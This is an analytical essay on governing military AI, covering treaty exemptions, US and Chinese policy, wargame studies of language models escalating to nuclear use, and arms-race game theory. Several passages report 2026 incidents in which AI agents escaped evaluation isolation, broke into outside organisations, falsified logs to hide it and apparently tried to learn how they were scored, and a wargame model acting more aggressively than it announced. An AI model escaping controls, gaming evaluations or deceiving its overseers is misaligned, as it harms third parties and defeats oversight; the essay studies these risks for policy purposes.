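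Triolo points out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Those rules could easily miss military laboratories. Each side would then hear about accidents at the other's companies but have to guess about those in the other's armed forces, which are probably the accidents that worry it most. The channel could still reduce the risk of misunderstanding, because a government could use it to explain a military accident that the other side had already noticed.

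### Six subjects, five sets of rules

The table compares the rules by subject. "Voluntary" means that states have endorsed a principle without a legal duty to follow it.

| Subject | Humanitarian law and Article 36 | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration and summits | CCW talks | US–China arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target selection | Binding | US policy, for weapons | Voluntary | Under discussion | Unwritten, for major operations |
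| Nuclear command | General rules on attacks | None | Voluntary, in the Seoul text | None | Statement on the decision to use weapons |
| Decision support | Binding for the resulting attack | None, if a human chooses the target | Voluntary | None, if a human chooses the target | Unwritten and unclear |
| Training of frontier models | None | None | None specific to training | None | None |
| Loss of control | Only a weapon's effects in war | US policy, for weapons | Voluntary ability to deactivate | Under discussion, for weapons | Possible subject for the channel |
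| Incident reporting | Suspected breaches, within the armed forces | No public reporting | None | None agreed | Channel planned |

The rules are strongest for target selection, where humanitarian law is binding and the United States has its own policy for weapons. They contain nothing specific about training frontier models. The rules on decision support and loss of control mostly become firmer as a system gets closer to firing at a target.

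It makes sense that the rules for military AI focus on the use of force, because armies do most of their harm that way and lawyers have had more than a century to write rules about it. Those rules would fit an accident during development poorly. Suppose a defence ministry trains an AI agent to find weaknesses in computer networks, and during a peacetime test the agent escapes and shuts down a foreign hospital. In a similar civilian case, according to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

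Humanitarian law would not apply to the ministry's accident, because there is no armed conflict. Directive 3000.09 would not apply either, because it excludes cyber capabilities. The Political Declaration would have encouraged the ministry to make sure it could switch the agent off. The Trump–Xi understanding concerns deliberate operations. The hospital's government might have a claim under the general law on state responsibility, if it could find out where the agent came from. The incident channel would be useful only between the United States and China, and only if they agree that it covers military accidents.

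One American document, NSPM-11, does deal with the development of military AI. It requires the systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and orders common methods for testing them. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is closer to a rule on loss of control than anything in the table. But NSPM-11 is a presidential instruction that a successor can cancel, outsiders have no right to enforce it, and the agencies will write some of the details in secret. It also defines "AI incident response", but the rest of the public text never uses the term.

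Some civilian rules, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53, apply to a company's frontier model before the army receives its copy. Defenders of the current arrangement can therefore argue that the gap over training matters little as long as companies build the frontier models. That argument would not cover a frontier model that a defence ministry trained for itself. NSPM-11 lets agencies develop AI internally and orders a plan for high-security computing facilities "to support next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The agencies may intend only to run commercial models there. If they trained their own, neither the EU's rules nor California's would apply, and their safety tests would depend mainly on the memorandum and the agencies' own policies under it.

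## Whether military-driven development makes AI more dangerous

Exempting military AI from governance agreements matters most if militaries develop or use AI more dangerously than companies do. Critics give five reasons to expect this: militaries hurry, keep secrets, remove safeguards, rely on AI where mistakes can kill people, and may train it to attack and deceive. The Pentagon has openly chosen speed over caution, but there is little sign that training models for military use has made any of them more dangerous, and the best-documented cases of AI agents escaping control in 2026 happened at commercial laboratories.

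### Pressure for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted its AI strategy on 9 January in a memo Hegseth signed. In it he calls military AI a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. Hegseth doesn't define the word, and he could conceivably mean agreement among officials, since the sentence comes in a paragraph on cycle times and adoption rates. The technical meaning seems more likely in a document about AI.

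The department's AI office must get suppliers' newest models onto military networks within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing models. The office ranks projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. The public text sets no target for errors or accidents, though the strategy also has classified annexes. One of the seven lead projects develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

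Hegseth also lists "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". He probably means that testing is itself a blocker, rather than something that blockers hold up, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute.

The board cannot waive some testing requirements. For example, Congress bars major weapons programmes from full production until they complete operational tests. Only department policy requires the tests in Directive 3000.09, so the board could perhaps waive them. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness: the directive calls for a new review after a model is updated, but doesn't define how substantial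 the update must be. If new models arrive every few months, how often the weapon is retested will depend on that definition.

Commanders have their own reason to want reliable weapons, since a drone that attacks its own side loses battles and an army can't change supplier halfway through one. This incentive is probably stronger than any a consumer chatbot maker faces, but it does less to prevent failures that appear only in war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that engineers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate Europe. Adjusting it to do well in those tests may make it worse in the tropics, and nobody finds out until an army uses it there.

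The hurry is also recent. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that under secretary Emil Michael thinks the department has historically used too little AI. If he is right, the present pressure comes largely from a policy that a later secretary could reverse, rather than from a natural tendency of armies to rush.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command and China's plans

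To carry out the policy, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, which is to build and supply drones and other robotic systems for all the armed forces. It is to be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*) and the first new one since Space Command in 2019 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

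Hegseth promised the command "service-like authorities", according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. This probably means it can buy its own equipment, as Special Operations Command does. Each armed service will also set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

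A command whose standing depends on fielding robots has a reason to field them early. But it could also improve testing by bringing together engineers and test ranges that the services now keep apart. It is too soon to know which effect will be stronger, since Hegseth had named only interim leaders when he announced the command. The war in Ukraine also supports the case for buying drones quickly, apart from any theory about a race with China. The Korea Times cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties there.

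China's policy has a similar aim, but its public documents contain no equally frank statement about risk. In his 2022 report to the Communist Party congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". China's military–civil fusion strategy also ties universities to the armed forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several Chinese systems that had reached the demonstration stage by 2024, including an aircraft that carries a swarm of drones, an uncrewed patrol ship, and ChatBIT, a language model for command work.

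On the other hand, a 2021 Chinese position paper urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Outsiders can't tell which of these attitudes the army follows in its testing, because China publishes much less about its forces than the United States does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think this kind of uncertainty is itself dangerous, because governments that don't know how well AI weapons work may overestimate them for fear of investing too little, and may even look for real wars in which to test them. Their position paper supports this point more with reasoning and scenarios than with recorded cases.

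### Secrecy

Khlaaf and West (2025) write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that companies keep the details of their models secret and armies classify how they use them. An outside researcher who suspects a flaw in a military AI system may be unable to examine either the model or its use.

The nuclear record suggests that secrecy can keep accident findings from the public for decades. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, but the public learned of his conclusion only in 2013. Engineers inside the programme learned from such accidents and built better safety devices, but nobody outside it could judge whether the improvements were enough.

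An army can review its AI in the same way, using experts with security clearances. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think governments could even agree on common testing standards without revealing sensitive details, because each would test its own weapons with its own staff. Internal review should work for known types of failure, such as a targeting model that confuses vehicles in unfamiliar terrain. It is less promising for failures nobody has thought of, because finding those is easier with many people looking.

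Military secrecy may also spread to civilian research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments that see AI as a military asset will restrict publication and travel, and that university laboratories will gradually take on classified work. Fewer researchers would then be free to publish the flaws they find, including those in models that hospitals use.

### Safeguards and safety standards

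The January strategy also requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", the demand behind the dispute with Anthropic. Deleting a contract clause doesn't change the model, but retraining it to stop refusing military tasks may also make it less cautious in other tasks, because the same training may produce both its refusals and its caution. However, a model that refuses a lawful request during an air raid is also dangerous.

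Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, see a deeper problem in how people decide that a system is safe. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate a technology's risks and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Safety engineers in many industries now work to numerical grades. In Khlaaf and West's example, the strictest grade allows a safety system to fail in at most one emergency in 10,000, and the loosest allows one in ten.

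Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without its numerical estimates of risk. A "safety case" traditionally meant a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular job. AI companies use the term for general claims about a model, such as that it will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. An army that buys the model may also accept the company's tests. Khlaaf and West say this happened with Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that assessed generative AI. It tested general capabilities instead of fitness for a defined military task, and its work led to a new unit for rapid experimentation. The Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security flaws.

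On this account, AI companies' standards are weaker than established military ones. This weakens the case against exemptions, because if an army's own rules are better than the AI industry's, exempting it from civilian AI law does little harm as long as it enforces those rules. The exemption becomes harmful when the army's leaders treat testing as an obstacle. Khlaaf and West expect that a country that lowers its standards to stay ahead of China will undermine that goal by fielding systems that China can exploit.

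In 2025 they considered it speculative that a model might undermine its developer's controls, but agents did roughly that in 2026. The incidents still support their demand for numerical estimates, because nobody had reliably estimated beforehand how likely such an escape was.

### AI advice in war and simulated nuclear crises

Some military decisions leave little room for error. Khlaaf and West cite press reports that Israel's army used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models are less accurate in Arabic. Another Israeli program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data, so it missed children without phones. Such errors accumulate when one system's output becomes the next one's input.

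Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply stricter oversight to any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions on lethal force, whether or not a person has the final say. That oversight would cover the targeting advice that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. They would also ban AI from issuing orders to soldiers and from making nuclear launch decisions.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues used a simulation to test how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, might behave when running countries. Each model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns, with options ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and they tended to build up arms against one another. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All of these models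 are now several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

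At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The percentages below cover each model's 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. The wins exclude games a model played against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack, or worse | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
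| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear-level actions led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

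GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have called it restrained, perhaps too restrained. Payne suspects that safety training made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance, but he can't prove it without access to OpenAI's training data.

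The rules of Payne's game explain some of the escalation. A side gains territory in proportion to how much more aggressively it acts than its opponent, and it wins if it gains enough. Civilian deaths don't affect who wins. A model that plays to win under these rules should escalate, and GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games because it mostly didn't. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, and that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding.

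No officers took part, which limits the results further. A simulation like this can show that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the task's framing, so good conduct in one test is weak evidence about the next. It can't show what a general would do with the model's advice, or whether that advice would make war more likely. It's also unclear whether officers would have been more careful in the same game, playing for the same points. The closest comparison Payne cites is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave a US–China crisis scenario to national security experts and to language models, and found the models more aggressive.

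A better experiment would give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice. The advice would plausibly affect their decisions, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite research in which people often deferred to faulty AI recommendations, especially under time pressure. Human approval therefore offers some protection, but probably less than it seems.

The players in Payne's study were ordinary commercial models that no military had trained. His results support concerns about how militaries might use AI, but they are not evidence that military development makes the models themselves more dangerous.

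### Training a model to attack

Armies want AI that can break into networks, mislead an enemy and find people to kill, and training a model for these tasks might change how it behaves elsewhere. Civilian research gives this idea some support. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The model then gave hostile or unethical answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and in some it argued that AI should enslave humans.

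However, the effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model that an army openly trains for authorised attacks might be closer to this second case, though there seems to be no public test of this.

A model can also learn to deceive without military training. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but once the conflict became serious, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Companies, like armies, work on adversarial skills. They test their models' ability to attack computer networks, partly to learn how dangerous the models are before releasing them, and the main accidents of 2026 occurred during such tests.

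### Commercial spending and commercial accidents

Commercial spending on AI is much larger than military spending, though many comparisons mix different kinds of spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The Pentagon's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomy, less than a fiftieth as much. But most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other vehicles, while the companies' total includes spending such as Amazon's on warehouses. The $350 billion that Hegseth asked Congress for in his September speech is even less comparable, because it covers defence in general.

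Sales of models are a closer match. Anthropic's agreement with the department averaged at most $100 million a year. The company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*), so the agreement would have supplied less than 0.2% of revenue. Sales through contractors such as Palantir would raise the share, but probably not enough to make the armed forces the customer that Anthropic designs its models for. Hegseth's strategy accepts this imbalance, since it relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI.

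These figures understate a government's influence. Anthropic estimates that the government's bans could cost it many times the value of the agreement. A classified programme could also be very dangerous despite a small budget. There is no good comparison for China, because its published defence budget has no separate figure for AI.

The 2026 accidents are the strongest evidence that AI can become dangerous without any military involvement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the July attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a cyber-security evaluation in which OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents that took part in the attack seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

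Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during evaluations that it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

As far as is publicly known, the companies ran these tests for their own purposes. Faulty isolation and agents that pursued a goal too far were enough to cause the accidents, without an arms race or military orders. Companies under commercial pressure can evidently make serious mistakes too.

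But commercial accidents are easier to discover than military ones. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and METR could then investigate. If a military agent broke into a foreign company, the victim might never learn where the attack came from, and the army would have good reasons to keep quiet. The absence of known military accidents is therefore weak evidence that military development is safer.

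OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack, according to Axios. A department whose leader has told it to treat risks "as if we were at war" might find it harder to pause, especially if it thought a rival had not paused.

### When armies use commercial models

At present, a military exemption probably does little to make companies' training of frontier models more dangerous. Armed forces buy too little from these companies to determine how fast they develop models, and the models' worst behaviour so far has appeared in civilian use. The exemption matters more after an army receives a model. The army then decides how soon to use it, how thoroughly to test it for the task, and whom to tell when it fails. The January strategy encourages earlier use and less testing, and secrecy affects who is told about failures.

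Armies that use commercial models benefit from the civilian rules that already apply to those models. They also benefit from civilian users, who may find faults before an army relies on the model. Hegseth's 30-day target gives those users less time to find faults.

Military dependence on commercial AI also spreads failures. Annett and Giordano describe plans to run xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified military networks. A flaw in such a model could affect an office assistant and an intelligence system at the same time. Khlaaf and West warn that someone who tampers with a commercial model's training data or software could gain a route into military systems, because commercial models and military systems are not kept separate. An army can depend on commercial AI even without a contract. Chinese researchers with military ties built ChatBIT on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

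The answer would change if armed forces began training their own frontier models, or bought so many that companies built for them first. The January strategy promises substantial spending on computing infrastructure, though the plan is to work through private companies. A ministry that trained its own model could combine the speed and secrecy of a military programme with a system as capable as the ones that escaped control in 2026. Military exemptions, which now mainly affect how armies use AI, would then also cover its development.

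## How an exemption changes the incentives in an arms race

Exempting military laboratories from an agreement could make a race more dangerous even if they were as careful as civilian ones, because an exemption changes what each state expects its rivals to do. Simple game theory models support the criticisms that an exemption can remove a state's reason to hold back and can push risky work into the sector with the fewest outside checks. Research on treaties gives some support to the main defence of exemptions, that rivals may sign an agreement only if it includes one.

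### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.4.

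The winner then switches on its AI. At a safety level of 0.4, the project has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams sets its safety at µ/(en), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between teams and µ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. The chance of disaster is one minus this safety level, so it rises with more teams or more enmity and falls when skill matters more.

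The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas produce when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities can make this race more dangerous. A team that sees a rival close behind can win by taking slightly fewer precautions, and so can the rival. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take big risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. But knowing rivals' capabilities can also reduce the danger. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when every team knows all capabilities.

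Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering the risk by merging teams and building trust between them. A treaty could also set a minimum level of safety, but a military exemption would remove that minimum for military teams, which are probably among the most hostile to one another. However, an exemption also helps armies keep their capabilities secret, and in most rows of the table secrecy is slightly safer than openness.

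### Catching up and learning about rivals

That argument for secrecy assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Its version has two states, and a setting called decisiveness determines how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 99% chance if it is 10.

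When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state little, so both states are more careful. Publishing capabilities also becomes safer. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with two very hostile states, it raises the risk only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the danger of discovering that the states are evenly matched is outweighed by the benefit of discovering that one is far ahead, which makes both compete less.

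The race is also more dangerous if the loser can cause harmful accidents too. Each state's safety then depends partly on the other's precautions, so each has less reason to take its own. This fits AI better than a race in which only the winner can cause harm, since the agents that escaped from company evaluations in 2026 did so before anyone had won the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate how secrecy can drive an arms race. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy had the opposite effect in the case of South Africa's nuclear programme, because rivals who did not know how far the programme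 had got did not race against it. The article has only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, which is enough to show that these effects can happen but not how often they do.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a race can become more or less dangerous when the state that is behind catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is weak, that state leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up, so catching up increases the shared risk. If the rivals are very hostile and the lagging state is already fairly close, it will gamble on technology it doesn't yet know how to use safely. Catching up then reduces the risk, because the state no longer needs to gamble.

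*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that desperate competitors take more risks. Participants who were behind tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Defence ministries may behave differently, since they have more to lose than people playing a game in a study and more people to persuade. But if governments behave similarly, an exemption would be most dangerous when used by a capable state that was slightly behind, because its army could keep taking risks after its companies had stopped.

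### An exemption in a two-state game

A smaller game with invented payoffs shows how an exemption affects a treaty. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has applied that term to rules on military AI, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*.

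Now suppose the states sign a treaty under which racing carries an expected penalty of 2, for example a 50% chance of being caught and a loss of 4 if caught. A's payoff from racing falls to 2 if B holds back and −1 if B races. Its payoffs from holding back are still 3 and 0, so holding back is now A's best choice whatever B does.

If the states then add a military exemption, a state that races through its armed forces faces no penalty. The payoffs return to those in the table, and both states race again without breaking the treaty.

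Any expected penalty above 1 would prevent this race. If inspectors had only a 20% chance of catching a violation, the expected penalty would be 0.8 and both states would race even without an exemption. The exemption would do no harm in this game if a state lost more than 1, through delays or lost customers, by handing a project to the army. That loss could be high in the United States, where private companies have most of the engineers and chips.

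An agreement can reward states for holding back instead of penalizing them for racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the invented game, a reward of 2 for holding back works as well as a penalty of 2 for racing. But if the pact covered only civilian work, a state could collect the reward and still race through its military programs.

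To use the game in earnest, one would have to know how each government ranks the four outcomes, how likely it thinks inspectors are to catch it, and what it would cost to move the work. Even the ranking is uncertain. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, show that it depends on how dangerous governments believe haste to be. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.)

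In the model, two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. Accelerating alone is worthwhile if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The expected gain from accelerating alone is then 2. If the governments put the shared cost at 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they put it at 3, neither wants to accelerate first, so both can keep to the normal pace without any penalty, as long as each believes the other is doing so. Once a rival accelerates, both countries will bear the shared cost anyway, so the best response is to accelerate too.

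An exemption can be harmful even between governments that both fear the technology. These governments need reassurance rather than a penalty, and an agreement that excludes the armed forces provides little reassurance.

The game applies only to agreements between rivals. The EU's AI Act would not regulate the American or Chinese army even without its military exemption, so the exemption did not remove a penalty that was restraining either of them.

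### Leakage into military programmes

An exemption can also cause leakage, in which some of the engineers, chips and money from civilian work that an agreement stops move to military programmes. With enough leakage, a ban can increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ban stops 100 units of civilian development, each carrying one unit of risk. Sixty units end entirely and 40 move to the military, where each carries three units of risk. The risk from this work rises from 100 to 120 units (40 × 3).

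In general, the ban increases total risk if the share of work that moves to the military, multiplied by the ratio of military to civilian risk, is greater than 1. Here the product is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the ban increases total risk. It would do so whenever more than a third of the work moves, if military work is three times as risky, or whenever military work is more than two and a half times as risky, if 40% of the work moves.

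If military and civilian work are equally risky, a ban that pushes some civilian work into exempt military programs can never be worse than no ban. If 40% of the banned work moved, risk would still be 60% lower than without the ban. Critics of exemptions therefore need evidence that military development is considerably riskier, and so far there is little.

To measure the share that moves, researchers would have to compare the chips, staff and budgets of military AI programmes after a restriction with what they would probably have been without it. An increase alone would prove little, since the Pentagon was already expanding its AI projects. The risk ratio is harder to measure because researchers would need records of accidents and near misses for comparable civilian and military work, and armies classify most of theirs.

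The formula also makes risk proportional to the amount of work. If most of the danger comes from a few of the largest training runs, a small leak that includes those runs could do more harm than the formula implies. But if armies lack the chips for runs of that size and mostly take over small projects, the formula could overstate the harm.

### What an exemption can buy

Defenders of exemptions can accept all of this and still argue that a limited agreement that includes the major powers is better than a strict one that doesn't. This trades depth for participation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

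"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" argues that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In its example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them and punish cheating by raising them again. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

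States that don't want to enforce much can choose shallow treaties and then obey them. Downs and colleagues compare such states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals, switches to easier music and makes no more mistakes than before. SALT II, an American–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, let each side increase its number of multiple-warhead missiles by 40% by 1985, roughly as both had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty was more ambitious, and its parties broke it. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan cheated often and in secret.

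An AI agreement with a military exemption could therefore have many members and almost perfect compliance while changing very little. The exemption might still be worthwhile if it attracted enough additional countries, but the tariff model can't show how many would join because it starts with two countries that have already decided to cooperate. The UN votes of 2026 suggest that an exemption sometimes attracts none, since governments split over texts that already excluded military AI.

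An example with invented numbers shows how participation and leakage interact. Suppose the world has 100 units of risky AI development. Without an exemption, the states that join an agreement have only 20 of those units between them, and halving their work removes 10. With an exemption, the major powers join too. The members now have 90 units, 60 of them civilian, and halving the civilian work removes 30.

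Before counting work that moves to the military, the exemption triples the benefit, from a reduction of 10 units to 30. If 40% of those 30 units moves to the military, 12 units are added back. If military work is equally risky, the reduction is 18 units, still more than the 10 under the smaller agreement without the exemption. If it is three times as risky, the 12 units count as 36 and total risk rises by 6. The example leaves out work that moves to countries outside the agreement, which would probably hurt the smaller agreement more.

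States can also make an agreement acceptable without a permanent exemption. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) studied escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. A government that signs a trade deal doesn't know how strongly its industries will demand protection in later years. With an escape clause, it can raise a tariff in a bad year, accept a penalty such as compensating the exporting country, and later return to the deal.

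Rosendorff and Milner find that an escape clause makes agreements easier to reach and longer lasting if the penalty for using it is the right size. If the penalty is too small, countries use the clause all the time, and if it is too large, they abandon the agreement in a crisis. In the two-state game, suppose a state could race openly for a year by accepting the penalty of 2. In a normal year racing gains a state only 1, so it would hold back. In an emergency that raised the gain to 3, it would accept the penalty and race.

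A military exemption looks like an escape clause that a state can use indefinitely without giving up anything in return. A state that wanted flexibility could instead accept a clause that required it to announce any suspension of its obligations, give up something in return and end the suspension by a fixed date.

The comparison with trade has limits, though. Exporters notice a new tariff quickly, and the government that imposed it can remove it later. A state that suspended an AI agreement for a year could hide much of what it did, and if a small lead is decisive, its rivals might never recover. Governments that believe this will want a very heavy penalty for suspending the agreement, or a ban on suspending it at all.

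### Disputes over the race itself

All these models assume that states are racing, which some researchers doubt. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He still worried that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to cut back on testing. His spending comparison predates the Pentagon's present strategy, but his concern about testing does not depend on that comparison.

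Governments' motives may also differ from those in the models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work by Barnhart, who compares the US-China rivalry over AI to the Space Race and stresses the role of prestige. If she is right, leakage may be a smaller danger than the formula implies, because a government gains little prestige from a secret military model.

Talk of a race may also help to cause one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that this rhetoric carries risks whether or not a race is under way. In RAND's model, accelerating is always the best response to a rival that accelerates. This suggests that a government that merely believes its rival is racing has reason to race, which gives the rival reason to do the same.

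During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the project if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Exemptions make such mistakes harder to correct. If a treaty kept inspectors out of military sites, an official's claim that the rival was secretly ahead would be hard to refute. But the sceptics' argument also weakens the case against exemptions, because armies that aren't racing have less reason to use an exemption dangerously.

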